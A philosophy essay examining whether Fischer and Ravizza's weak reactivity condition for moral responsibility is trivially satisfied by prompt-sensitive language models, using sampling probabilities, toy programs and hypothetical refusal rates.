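# Whether Weak Reactivity to Reasons Is Trivially Satisfied by Prompt-Sensitive Language Models

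## Weak reactivity and the theory of responsibility it belongs to

An agent is morally responsible for an action when other people can appropriately praise, blame, thank or resent the agent for it. On the traditional view, the agent must know enough about what they are doing and have some kind of control over it. Reasons-responsive theories identify this control with the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act in light of them. The most influential of these theories is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that responsibility requires a stronger capacity to recognise reasons than to act on them.

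The lighter demand, the one on acting, is called weak reactivity. An agent meets it if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise and acts otherwise for that reason. The condition is deliberately easy to meet, because we ordinarily blame people who see that they ought to stop but carry on regardless. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make this look like a problem. Their outputs often change when their input text changes, a tendency known as prompt sensitivity. Since the possible texts are endless, it seems that some change would make any such model act otherwise, and that every model therefore meets the condition. Whether they do depends on the exact wording of the condition and on the theory around it.

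### Guidance control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two driving cases to introduce the kind of control that responsibility requires. In the first case, a driver turns a working car to the right and could have turned it to the left. Fischer calls the actual steering "guidance control" and the power to steer somewhere else "regulative control". In the second case, the steering has a fault the driver doesn't know about, and the car would have veered right even if the driver had tried to turn it in another direction. The driver never tries, so the fault has no effect, and the car goes right because the driver guides it there. This driver has guidance control without regulative control.

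The driver with the faulty car could at least have tried to go left, but in thought experiments in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the agent cannot do even that. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, retells one that Fischer and Ravizza use. Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make Sam shoot the mayor if he is about to do anything else. Sam shoots the mayor for contemptible reasons of his own, so the device stays idle. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer concludes that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about and does not require that the agent could have done otherwise.

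*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) reports the resulting definition, on which an agent has guidance control of an action exactly when the mechanism that produces the action is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean, roughly, the way an action comes about, not a separate thing inside the agent. Ordinary practical reasoning is one kind of mechanism, and direct electronic stimulation of the brain is another. He relies on intuitions about clear cases to tell one kind from another, which leaves the unclear cases open.

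Sam's case shows why the theory tests the mechanism and not the whole agent. With the device in his head, Sam would shoot the mayor whatever reasons he had. But if the same deliberation ran without the device, in a situation where Sam had an excellent reason to spare the mayor, he might well spare him. This is true of the process that actually led to the shooting, even though Sam had no alternative.

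Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for moral responsibility, because hypnosis, brainwashing or secret brain stimulation could give someone a mechanism that responds to reasons well enough. Fischer therefore adds the ownership requirement. On his account, a mechanism becomes an agent's own through certain of the agent's beliefs, including the belief that they are morally responsible.

Passing the whole test does not make anyone blameworthy either. Fischer distinguished responsibility from blameworthiness as early as 1987, in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, where he pointed out that someone can be responsible for a morally neutral act. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) make the same distinction in *Replies*, when they answer critics of the book. A responsible agent is an apt target for attitudes such as resentment, respect and gratitude, but whether anyone ought to adopt one of these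 attitudes, all things considered, is a separate question. The conditions below therefore determine who is a candidate for praise and blame without settling who deserves either.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Responsiveness to reasons consists of two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, that is, to see that some fact counts for or against doing something. Reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one has recognised. A person can be receptive without being reactive, as when someone sees clearly that a fact counts against an action but is unable to act on that insight.

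Capacities concern what an agent would do as well as what it does, so a single observed action reveals little about them. Philosophers therefore analyse capacities by asking what the agent would do in various scenarios, which are possible situations, actual or not (many writers call them "possible worlds"). *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives a rough version of the idea such theories share: an agent acts in a reasons-responsive way if the agent would refrain in a range of scenarios that contain a sufficient reason to refrain. A sufficient reason is a consideration strong enough to justify acting otherwise, all things considered. A scenario can contain a sufficient reason even if the agent fails to recognise it.

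Todd and Tognazzini explain the standard for receptivity with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50, but would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it at $5 million. Then there is at least one scenario in which your way of deciding would lead you to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise. But suppose you would not have recognised any such reason at $6 million. Your grasp of prices would then be very puzzling. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless some explanation makes sense of this combination, you are not responsible for buying the ticket even at $50.

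Regular receptivity excludes such a buyer. It requires that there be scenarios in which a sufficient reason to do otherwise exists, the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises the reason. These scenarios must also form an understandable pattern of recognition. The draft paper *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes the book's account of such a pattern, in which the agent grasps how reasons fit together, why one is stronger than another, and why anyone who accepts one reason as sufficient must also accept a stronger one.

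Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview to judge whether a pattern is understandable. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations, and the pattern passes if the answers make sense to the questioner given the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs. The philosopher Michael McKenna notes that the questioner is idealised as sane and reasonable to ensure that the agent is in touch with reality, since a coherent delusion would otherwise pass. The standard tolerates lapses because everyone makes mistakes about reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza leave the required degree of regularity to judgement.

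Weak reactivity asks for much less. In Todd and Tognazzini's statement of it, the kind of mechanism that actually operates is weakly reactive if and only if some possible scenario has all of these features:

1. There is a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
2. The same kind of mechanism operates.
3. The agent recognises the sufficient reason.
4. The agent, on that basis, chooses to do otherwise and does so for that reason.

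A buyer is weakly reactive to reasons if they would refuse to buy at $5 million because they recognize that the price is a sufficient reason not to. This one scenario is enough, whatever they would do at $500 or $5,000.

All four features must occur together in one scenario. An agent who recognises a sufficient reason in one situation and acts differently for no reason in another does not pass. The fourth clause also requires the agent to do otherwise for the sufficient reason. Suppose the buyer sees that the price is absurd, reaches for a credit card anyway, and leaves only because a friend telephones. The first three clauses hold, but the fourth does not, because the buyer left on account of the call rather than the price.

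A mechanism that is regularly receptive and weakly reactive is moderately reasons-responsive. Some of the reasons the agent recognises must be moral, but the reason the agent reacts to can be of any sort. A person who understands moral considerations but would change course only to save money can therefore satisfy both requirements.

### Strong, weak and moderate reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza reached the moderate condition after rejecting a stricter one and a looser one. The stricter is strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism has it if, in every scenario where it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts accordingly. In symbols, let S(w) mean that scenario w contains a sufficient reason to do otherwise, M(w) that the same kind of mechanism operates there, R(w) that the agent recognises the reason,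 and A(w) that the agent does otherwise for it. Strong reasons-responsiveness is then

for every w: if S(w) and M(w), then R(w) and A(w).

A mechanism that fails to respond to even one sufficient reason is not strongly responsive. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a weak-willed shoplifter, whose desire to steal is not overwhelming and who steals knowing that it is wrong. He recognised a sufficient reason not to steal and did not act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, neither he nor anybody else who knowingly does wrong out of weakness would be responsible. Only wrongdoers who had no sufficient reason to do otherwise could be blamed, which is nearly the opposite of ordinary practice.

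The obvious repair is to replace "every" with "some", as Fischer's earlier proposal, weak reasons-responsiveness, does. It requires only that there be some scenario in which the actual mechanism is held fixed, there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. The weak-willed shoplifter then counts as responsible, provided that some such reason would have stopped him. But the condition also counts agents as responsible when their behaviour makes no sense. The same paper describes a shoplifter who would refrain only if a teenager at the café next door were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*, which the shoplifter would take as a reason not to steal. Sensitivity to one such eccentric reason does not seem to make anyone responsible.

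Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, and adding more scenarios does not solve it. McKenna discusses a woman, Edwina, who helps a man called Edward and would have withheld her help only if he had been wearing a New York Yankees cap. Suppose she would also have withheld it if he had just been singing a Beatles song, or if he had smelled of garlic. She now does otherwise in three kinds of scenario instead of one, but her conduct is just as perverse, because there is still no sane relation between the facts and what she treats as a reason.

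Whiteley argued in her 1992 thesis that responsiveness to some possible reason or other is not enough for responsibility, and that one would have to restrict which reasons count. McKenna records that Fischer himself called the weak condition a "first approximation" in 1994. In the book, Fischer and Ravizza use it for a preliminary sketch and replace it in the next chapter with the moderate condition, which is stricter about recognition but requires the same reactivity. The table shows how the three conditions apply to the two shoplifters.

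| Condition | Recognition of reasons | Reaction to reasons | Weak-willed shoplifter | Shoplifter stopped only by the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | In every scenario with a sufficient reason | In every such scenario | Not responsible (implausible) | Not responsible |
| Weak | In one scenario | In one scenario | Responsible | Responsible (implausible) |
| Moderate | In an understandable pattern of scenarios | In one scenario | Responsible | Not responsible |

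Weak reasons-responsiveness and weak reactivity have confusingly similar names and, taken alone, nearly the same content. Both require one scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does so; the definition of weak reactivity explicitly adds that the agent acts for that reason. Weak reasons-responsiveness was meant as the whole responsiveness requirement, whereas weak reactivity is one half of a requirement whose other half is regular receptivity. An agent that responds to reasons in a strange pattern can therefore be weakly reactive, and if the theory excludes such an agent, it does so through receptivity.

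### Why one scenario is held to be enough

The moderate condition requires more for recognizing reasons than for reacting to them. This difference needs an explanation, because if one instance of recognition proves so little, it is unclear why one instance of reaction should prove anything.

Fischer and Ravizza answer that reactivity is "all of a piece" (pages 73 and 74 of the book). If a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it "can react to all such reasons", in the words that Todd and Tognazzini quote. Receptivity is not unified in this way, since a person may recognise one reason and miss another, as the ticket buyer shows. According to a passage from page 75 quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a pattern of recognition makes it plausible that the mechanism has the "cognitive power" to recognise the reason the agent actually had, while any reaction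 at all makes it plausible that the mechanism has the "executive power" to react to that reason.

The argument goes from an imagined scenario to the actual one. Suppose that the weak-willed shoplifter would put the goods back if he noticed a guard watching him. In that scenario he deliberates and acts on a reason, the risk of arrest. He deliberates in the same way in the actual shop, where the reason against stealing is that it is wrong. Since this kind of deliberation can lead him to act on a reason he recognises, and since this power does not vary with the reason, he could have acted on the moral reason too, though he did not. A person in the grip of a truly irresistible urge has no such power, and Fischer and Ravizza want their condition to mark this difference.

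Under the doctrine, the shoplifter can react to the wrongness of theft, but it doesn't follow that he would do so in half of all scenarios, or even in a tenth. He might react to a recognised reason in one scenario out of a million and still count as having the executive power in all the others. That one scenario is evidence of the capacity, and the theory sets no minimum on how often he exercises it.

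The argument therefore depends on the inference from one reason to all reasons. Without it, the guard scenario would show only that the shoplifter can react to guards, not that he can react to the reason he actually had. Todd and Tognazzini report that commentators have widely criticised this doctrine, and Alfred Mele objected to the one-scenario rule with the case of a man whom only an extreme reason would move. Fischer and Ravizza reaffirmed the doctrine in reply to Mele in 2000, though according to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer later argued that the fundamentals of the theory can survive without it. These texts support the doctrine with a picture of human deliberation in which people use a single power to act on whatever reasons their judgement supplies. The picture has some appeal as an account of people, but one would have to establish separately whether any other kind of mechanism has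 such a unified power.

### How a language model produces an output

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which its developers set by training it on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The whole input is called the prompt, and it includes the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results that other software has added. In ordinary use the weights stay the same from one request to the next. So if one model with the same settings produces different responses to two requests, the difference comes from the prompts or from chance.

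For a given prompt the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into next-token probabilities, the probability of each token as the continuation of the text so far:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Lowering T concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. With the same scores, the probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2.

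The software around the network then chooses a token. Under random sampling, it draws one according to the probabilities, so in the example at T = 1 the answer is "no" about three times in ten, even when the prompt stays the same. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, which is what random sampling approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. In either case, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it chooses a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time for the same prompt, although small rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

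The decoding method affects what an observer can learn from a changed answer. If an edit to the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer under greedy decoding switches from "yes" to "no", even though the probabilities have hardly changed. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 has a far larger effect, but the greedy answer stays "yes". Comparing single greedy outputs would therefore rank the two edits in the wrong order, and an observer would need the probabilities, or a large number of random samples, to detect the mistake.

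Many current models also write long intermediate working before they answer. The answer then depends on that working as well as on the prompt, and under random sampling two runs on the same prompt can diverge early and reach different decisions.

### What counts as a model's action

Fischer and Ravizza's condition concerns doing otherwise, and a model that produces different words has not necessarily done anything different. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is something I have to decline" share almost no words, but both are refusals of the same request. For a language model, "action" here means a class of outputs that amount to the same decision. This usage leaves open whether a model is an agent.

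Three kinds of output suit this treatment. A refusal is a decision not to do what the user asked, and its opposite is compliance. A verdict settles a question one way or the other, such as whether a lie in a certain story was permissible or whether an applicant should get a loan. A tool call is text in a fixed format that other software reads and carries out, which lets a model send an email, delete a file or make a payment. Tool calls come closest to ordinary human action, since they change something outside the conversation. Verdicts need more care, because a model may output the verdict that a person in a story ought to tell the truth, yet behave quite differently when it is itself in a position to deceive.

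Once the classes are in place, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that belong to it. If x is the prompt and a the action,

P(a | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every text y that counts as a.

The probability of a single text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers can't list every text that amounts to a refusal, so they sample many outputs, have human readers or a second model classify them, and count the share in each class. An edit to the prompt can change the wording of nearly every output without changing the probability of refusal. It can also reverse a decision by changing a single output token, such as "approve" to "deny" in a tool call.

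Whether two outputs count as the same action depends on how finely one describes the action. Suppose that one prompt leads a model to give instructions for mixing two cleaning products, and another leads it to give the same instructions with a warning about fumes. The model did otherwise the second time if the action is described as "gave the instructions without a warning", but not if it is described as "gave the instructions". Human action raises the same difficulty, but context usually settles which description matters. With a model, the researcher has to fix the description before looking at the outputs, because almost any two long texts differ in some way that one could later call a different action.

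## The argument that any prompt-sensitive model meets the condition

Some writers use a one-scenario condition to argue that AI systems are agents. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) names five capacities that a full digital agent needs: preserving itself, starting actions unprompted, keeping a continuous psychology, having a stable personality, and being weakly reasons-responsive. She holds that the weak form of responsiveness is enough for both human and artificial agents, and writes that current models "arguably" already display some reasons-responsiveness.

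Sekatskaya appeals to a stronger ability than her condition requires. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles such cases, so she infers that a model which handles them must be able to track people's reasons. But her condition requires a model to respond to reasons in only one scenario. Her source for the condition, page 44 of Fischer and Ravizza's book, describes weak reasons-responsiveness, an early version that they later replaced, and not weak reactivity. A model could satisfy it while recognising reasons in a pattern as strange as that of the shoplifter who would stop only for a Bukowski novel.

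Some writers also use a low threshold less formally. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, writes that language models "easily satisfy" the requirement to consider reasons and take them into account, because the strength of an argument affects whether it convinces them. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave models moral dilemmas and then added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure. On Porter's account, the hypothesis that the models respond to reasons would be false if their decisions stayed the same throughout. This test would not refute the hypothesis for a model that changed its decisions for no good reason. Porter also counts adjustment to social pressure as evidence of responsiveness, although such pressure is often no reason to change one's mind.

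### The premises

The low threshold makes it easier for these writers to argue that models respond to reasons, but a critic can also use it to object to the condition itself. Nobody seems to have published this triviality argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. One scenario is enough for weak reactivity.
2. A prompt-sensitive model's output changes under almost any change to its prompt.
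3. Some changes to a prompt add a sufficient reason to act otherwise.
4. So every prompt-sensitive model acts otherwise in some scenario that contains a sufficient reason to do so, and is therefore weakly reactive.
5. So we learn nothing about a prompt-sensitive model from the fact that it is weakly reactive.

The first premise follows from the definition, and the third is hard to deny. Suppose a user asks for a peanut cake recipe for a party, and the model supplies one. If the user adds that the guest of honour has a severe peanut allergy, the new prompt contains a sufficient reason to suggest a different cake. We can call this a reason-adding edit. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same request would be an irrelevant edit, because it doesn't change the reasons for or against the recipe.

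The second premise is plausible for wording but much less so for decisions, and how often edits change a model's decisions is an empirical question. Even if the premise were true of decisions, the conclusion would not follow. If 99 per cent of edits changed a model's decision, all the edits that add a reason could still be in the other 1 per cent, and the model would not respond to added reasons at all. Such a model is conceivable but unlikely, because there are endlessly many ways to add a reason and the argument needs only one of them to change the decision. The critic can therefore replace the second premise with the weaker claim that, for any action a model performs, at least one edit that adds a reason would lead it to do something else.

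The fourth step has a larger gap. The definition requires the agent to recognise the sufficient reason and act otherwise for that reason, but the premises mention only that the output changes when a reason is present. They also assume that the same kind of mechanism operates before and after the edit. The argument succeeds only if, whenever the output changes, the model has recognised the reason and acted for it through the same kind of mechanism as before the edit.

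### The version from probability

When software samples a model's tokens at random, the model seems to pass even more easily, because it can then act otherwise without any change to the prompt. The exponentials in the formula for next-token probabilities are always greater than zero, so at any temperature above zero every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text, as a product of such numbers, is above zero too. For every prompt x and every text y that fits within the length limit, then,

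P(y | x) > 0.

For any prompt that contains a sufficient reason to refuse, let y be a refusal. The model outputs y in some possible run. The critic no longer needs an experiment to show that models can change their decisions, because this follows from the formula.

The probability in question may be absurdly small. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long and each token, when its turn comes, has a probability of one in a thousand. The probability of the whole refusal is

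(10⁻³)²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰.

A machine that had drawn a billion outputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 in 10³⁴ chance of producing this text. The assumption that every token is equally improbable is pessimistic, though, because once a text has begun with "Sorry", the rest of an apology is no longer surprising. If the first token has a probability of one in a thousand and each of the other 19 has a probability of 0.9, the refusal appears about once in 7,400 runs. There are also many ways to word a refusal, and their probabilities add up. The critic's argument doesn't depend on these probabilities, because weak reactivity sets no minimum frequency, and on that reading a scenario with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ counts as much as any other.

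However, the guarantee depends on the decoding method. Software often discards improbable tokens before it samples, and Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes two common ways of doing this. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the three most probable first tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, and all the others share the remaining 0.02. With a threshold of 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps those three and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero, so a refusal that has to begin with a one-in-a-thousand token is impossible. Under top-k sampling with k set to 50, the refusal is possible only if each of its tokens is among the 50 most probable at its step.

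Greedy decoding removes the guarantee, because it gives one text a probability of one and every other text a probability of zero. Porter ran the dilemmas at a temperature of zero so that the same prompt would always produce the same output. For a model run this way, the critic must return to the claim that some reason-adding edit would change its decision. Even ordinary sampling does not quite match the formula, because computers round extremely small numbers down to zero.

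So a model with the same weights can have the guarantee at one setting and lack it at another. It is hard to believe that an operator could give a model part of the control that responsibility requires by raising the temperature above zero. The proof also doesn't depend on the reason in the prompt. It assigns a positive probability to a refusal even when there is no reason to refuse, and to any string of nonsense. It shows only that the model could output a refusal when a reason is present, which is much less than the definition requires.

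Keshet reaches a similar verdict on sampling, arguing that randomness introduces "indeterminacy, not authorship". But he also denies that language models can respond to reasons at all, arguing that statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This second claim needs more support than the facts about sampling provide. A statistical description of a system need not rule out a description in terms of reasons, just as a description of neurons firing does not show that a person had no reason for voting as they did. List (2025) makes this point in defence of artificial agency in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He holds that we should ask which level of description better explains what a system does.

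### Three meanings of "trivial"

The objection that language models trivially satisfy weak reactivity can mean that nothing could fail the condition, that all models in fact meet it, or that they meet it because of a property unrelated to reasons. Each of these claims could be true while another is false, so they need separate answers.

Weak reactivity is not a logically empty condition, because some systems would fail it. A program that prints "approved" in response to every input fails because there is no scenario in which it does otherwise. A prompt-sensitive model would also fail if it were sensitive to everything except reasons. Such a model may be unlikely in practice, but it is a counterexample to the narrower claim that no prompt-sensitive model could fail.

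Suppose instead that some things fail the condition but every language model, from the crudest to the most capable, meets it. The condition would then be useless for telling models apart. Something similar may have happened to fluent speech as a test of responsibility. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that, before language models existed, anything that could speak and reason could also be held to account for what it said, so people could safely treat fluent speech as a sign of a responsible speaker. That sign became less reliable as the range of things that could speak grew. Likewise, reacting to a reason in one scenario might have been good evidence of a general capacity when only humans and other animals were under consideration.

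Weak reactivity can be a reasonable requirement even if every prompt-sensitive model meets it. Fischer and Ravizza designed their theory as a whole to separate responsible agents from the rest, and weak reactivity is only one part of it. If no current model is responsible, the requirements of regular receptivity and ownership may exclude them. Similarly, a job advertisement can reasonably ask for a degree and fluent Japanese even if every applicant has a degree. The fact that every model meets the condition becomes a serious objection only if the same models also meet the other requirements.

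The objection that models pass because of the wrong property is more damaging, because it applies regardless of the pass rate. Two very simple programs illustrate it.

The first program, a coin-flipper, ignores the user's question and answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a friend, and it answers "yes". The user then adds that the friend gambled away the last three loans, and this time it answers "no". In this scenario there is a sufficient reason not to lend the money, and the program has changed its answer. If the user tried twenty versions of the reason, the chance of at least one "no" would be 1 − (1/2)²⁰, or more than 99.9999 per cent. Yet the reason made no difference, because the probability of "no" was one half both before and after the user mentioned gambling.

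The second program replaces the coin with a hash function, so its answer depends on the prompt. A hash function turns any text into a number, and the slightest change to the text produces an unrelated number. The program answers "yes" if the number is even and "no" if it is odd, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. About half of all edits change the answer, and since there are endlessly many edits that add a reason, many of those change it. For a particular pair of prompts, it may even be true that the answer would have stayed "yes" if the user had not added the sentence about gambling. But adding a comma could also have changed the answer to "no". If the user reworded the sentence in ten ways without altering its meaning, the chance that the program would answer "no" every time is only 1 in 1,024.

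List's account of control helps to explain what the hash program lacks. In his sense, a mental state causes an action only if the agent would not perform the action without the state, and would still perform it in other similar circumstances where the state is present. His example is a committee member whose intention to vote "yes" leads them to raise an arm. One can apply both tests to a reason in a prompt. In the hash program, the sentence about gambling may pass the first test, since removing it can restore the old answer. It fails the second, because the new answer does not hold when the wording changes. The friend's gambling affects the output only through the exact characters that describe it.

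A language model could in principle be a very elaborate hash program. List discusses the worry that models give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which would count against their having stable beliefs and so against their being agents. On the critic's argument, then, models meet the reactivity condition because of a tendency that otherwise looks like evidence against agency. There is some evidence that models are not like hash programs throughout. List cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that held up when the wording of the prompt varied. A hash program has no such representations. Still, a model can represent a fact stably without acting on it. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) raises a related doubt about the suggestion that a model exercises control each time it is prompted, by choosing one text over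 another. On this view, a system may hold complex representations of moral judgments and still lack relevant control over the matters they concern.

Good behaviour would not settle the question either. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that conformity to norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. We hold people accountable precisely when they break a norm, and training can produce refusals and stock safety phrases without the capacity to resolve a new conflict between norms. A system that decided by coin flip could happen to refuse every dangerous request for a week, but not because the requests were dangerous.

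### Almost every human passes too

A defender of the condition can reply that people meet it just as easily. Mele's objection to the one-scenario rule was that even someone with an extreme phobia or addiction would usually act otherwise given a strong enough reason. In reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept that such people can be responsible, but they deny that everyone passes. The condition is a minimum threshold, but it still excludes people with truly irresistible urges. It also excludes anyone whose behaviour someone else controls by manipulating their brain, whom Fischer and Ravizza compare to a marionette.

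Other theories of this family draw the line in a similar place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that compulsive agents who are unresponsive to appropriate considerations do not act of their own free will, while agents who respond to some range of considerations do. Such a threshold can be useful even if few people fall below it, because blaming those few would wrong them.

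This reply answers the charge that the condition is empty, and it shows that a high pass rate is not a problem in itself. A driving test that nearly everyone passes may still test driving. It would not if candidates could pass by flipping a coin, but we could not tell the two kinds of test apart by their pass rates. With people, Fischer and Ravizza can assume that someone who acts otherwise in the crucial scenario has deliberated and acted on the reason. The critic's premises do not justify assuming this of a language model, and without that assumption the comparison with humans fails.

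## Acting otherwise for a reason, and merely acting otherwise

The triviality argument relies on the premise that a model has reacted to a reason if its output changes when the reason is present. But a change in output is not enough, because the fourth clause of the definition, which Todd and Tognazzini call crucial, requires the agent to do otherwise for that reason. This requirement is easy to leave out. Porter, for example, defines responsiveness to reasons as a system's ability to adjust its behaviour when it receives new information or reasons. A thermostat fits that definition because it can adjust to new information.

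### What it takes to act for a reason

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why we act from the reasons for which we act. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but he didn't stay away for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings likewise explain why it behaves as it does. When an added sentence changes a language model's output, the sentence is one of the reasons why the output changed, and the same is true of an added comma that changes the output.

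Even a reason that the agent recognises can cause an action without being the reason for which the agent acts. Suppose the concert-goer sees that $5 million is an absurd price for a ticket. The thought of so much money gives them a headache, and they go home to lie down. Recognising the price caused them to leave without a ticket, but their reason for leaving was the headache. Philosophers call it deviant causation when a reason causes the behaviour it supports, but in the wrong way. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, touches on this when he describes the philosopher Randolph Clarke's notion of "direct active control", which involves acting as a result of reasons in an appropriate, nondeviant way. It is hard to say in general which ways are appropriate, though cases like the headache are easy to spot.

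Language models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the user who wants a peanut cake recipe pastes in a long medical file that records the guest's allergy. The software cuts the original request to fit the prompt within a length limit, so the model replies with a request for instructions instead of a recipe. The file contained a sufficient reason not to supply the recipe, and adding the file caused the change, but any other file of that length would have had the same effect.

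Some accounts of acting for a reason require more than the right causal route. *Two kinds of purposive action* holds that someone who acts for a reason is aware of having reasons, even if those reasons are not foremost in mind. They typically feel that what they are doing is reasonable and know that they could explain it. If the feeling were essential, no experiment on a model's outputs could establish that the model acted for a reason. But Fischer and Ravizza's clause doesn't mention a feeling.

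### Possibility and ability

The argument from probability counts any refusal that random sampling could produce as a reaction to a reason. In a 2006 paper on a different question, whether responsibility requires alternative possibilities, Fischer distinguishes an agent's ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something different happens, perhaps by accident or through a random process. This distinction helps to show what is wrong with the argument from probability.

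Fischer argues that the mere possibility of events going differently does little to make an agent responsible. He imagines an agent who is not responsible because she has no alternatives, then adds the possibility that she involuntarily blushes and a neurosurgeon, seeing the blush, intervenes. She now has an alternative of a sort, but it is very hard to believe that a possible blush could make anyone responsible, and Fischer compares this belief to alchemy.

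Applying the distinction to weak reactivity extends Fischer's argument. He denies that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, so we can't object on his behalf that a model lacked this ability. In his theory, hypothetical scenarios matter because they reveal the dispositions of the process that actually occurred. He allows for this even with the blush, which he says makes no difference "in itself and apart from" what it indicates about the actual events. So we should ask what a possible refusal indicates about the process by which the model in fact complied. If the refusal is equally probable with and without the reason, as with the coin-flipper, we learn only how the software samples, not how the model handles reasons.

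Randomness doesn't prevent a model from acting for a reason either. Fischer reports an argument by Clarke that begins with an agent who acts for reasons in a deterministic world. Clarke replaces the determinism with a suitable kind of indeterministic causation and contends that the agent still has control. Similarly, if a reason in the prompt raises the probability of a refusal by an appropriate route, the refusal can be a reaction to that reason even though the software draws each token at random.

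### Three models compared

Suppose a user asks how to open the lock of a flat without the key. In a second version, the user adds that the tenant has a restraining order against them, which is a sufficient reason to refuse. In a third, the user only replaces "flat" with "apartment", which is irrelevant. The table gives the probability that each of three imaginary models refuses, and the flip rate for each edit, which is the share of prompt pairs on which the model's decision differs.

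| Model | Refusal, request as first put | Refusal, reason added | Refusal, irrelevant edit | Flip rate, reason added | Flip rate, irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 43% | 42% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 86% | 10% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 86% | 59% |

The flip rates assume that the software draws the two answers independently. If the model refuses the first prompt with probability p and the second with probability q, its decisions differ when it refuses one and complies with the other:

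flip rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For model A and the added reason, this is 0.30 × 0.68 + 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.428, or about 43 per cent.

This figure alone could make A seem more responsive to reasons than it is, because A's two decisions would differ 42 per cent of the time even if the user sent the original request twice. Nearly half of the flips after the reason-adding edit also go the wrong way, with A refusing the original request and then complying once it has the information about the court order. The reason effect, the change in the probability of refusal, is only 0.02 for A but 0.85 for Model B. Fewer than one in a hundred of B's flips go the wrong way.

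A's many flips are therefore no evidence that it is reactive to reasons, but they don't show that it isn't. A more serious reason, such as a plan to kill the tenant, might raise its probability of refusal to 0.99. Even the 0.02 difference would be enough if it came from A recognising the court order as a reason and refusing on that basis, because weak reactivity requires no minimum frequency. But a researcher would need about 8,400 runs on each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 0.30 and 0.32 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten runs on each prompt would be plenty for B.

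Model C has the same reason effect as B, but changing "flat" to "apartment", which gives it no reason to refuse, also raises its probability of refusal by 0.55. C may still sometimes refuse for the reason, just as a nervous guard who raises the alarm whenever a cat walks past can still raise it for a burglar because he is a burglar. But C's refusals are weaker evidence that it reacts to the reason, since much of the increase from 0.05 to 0.90 might come from a general sensitivity to edits. Whether responsibility requires a model to be steadier than C depends on whether we should add a threshold for the reason effect to the theory.

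### Cues and implied instructions

Model B appears to refuse because of the danger to the tenant, but the three probabilities can't establish this. B might refuse whenever a question about locks contains the words "court order". A researcher could check by keeping the words and removing the reason, with a prompt in which the user says that the court order keeping them out of their own flat has ended and that they have lost the key. If B still refuses nine times in ten, it is probably responding to the words. The researcher could also state the danger without mentioning a court. But for any finite set of such tests, some more complicated cue would produce the same results.

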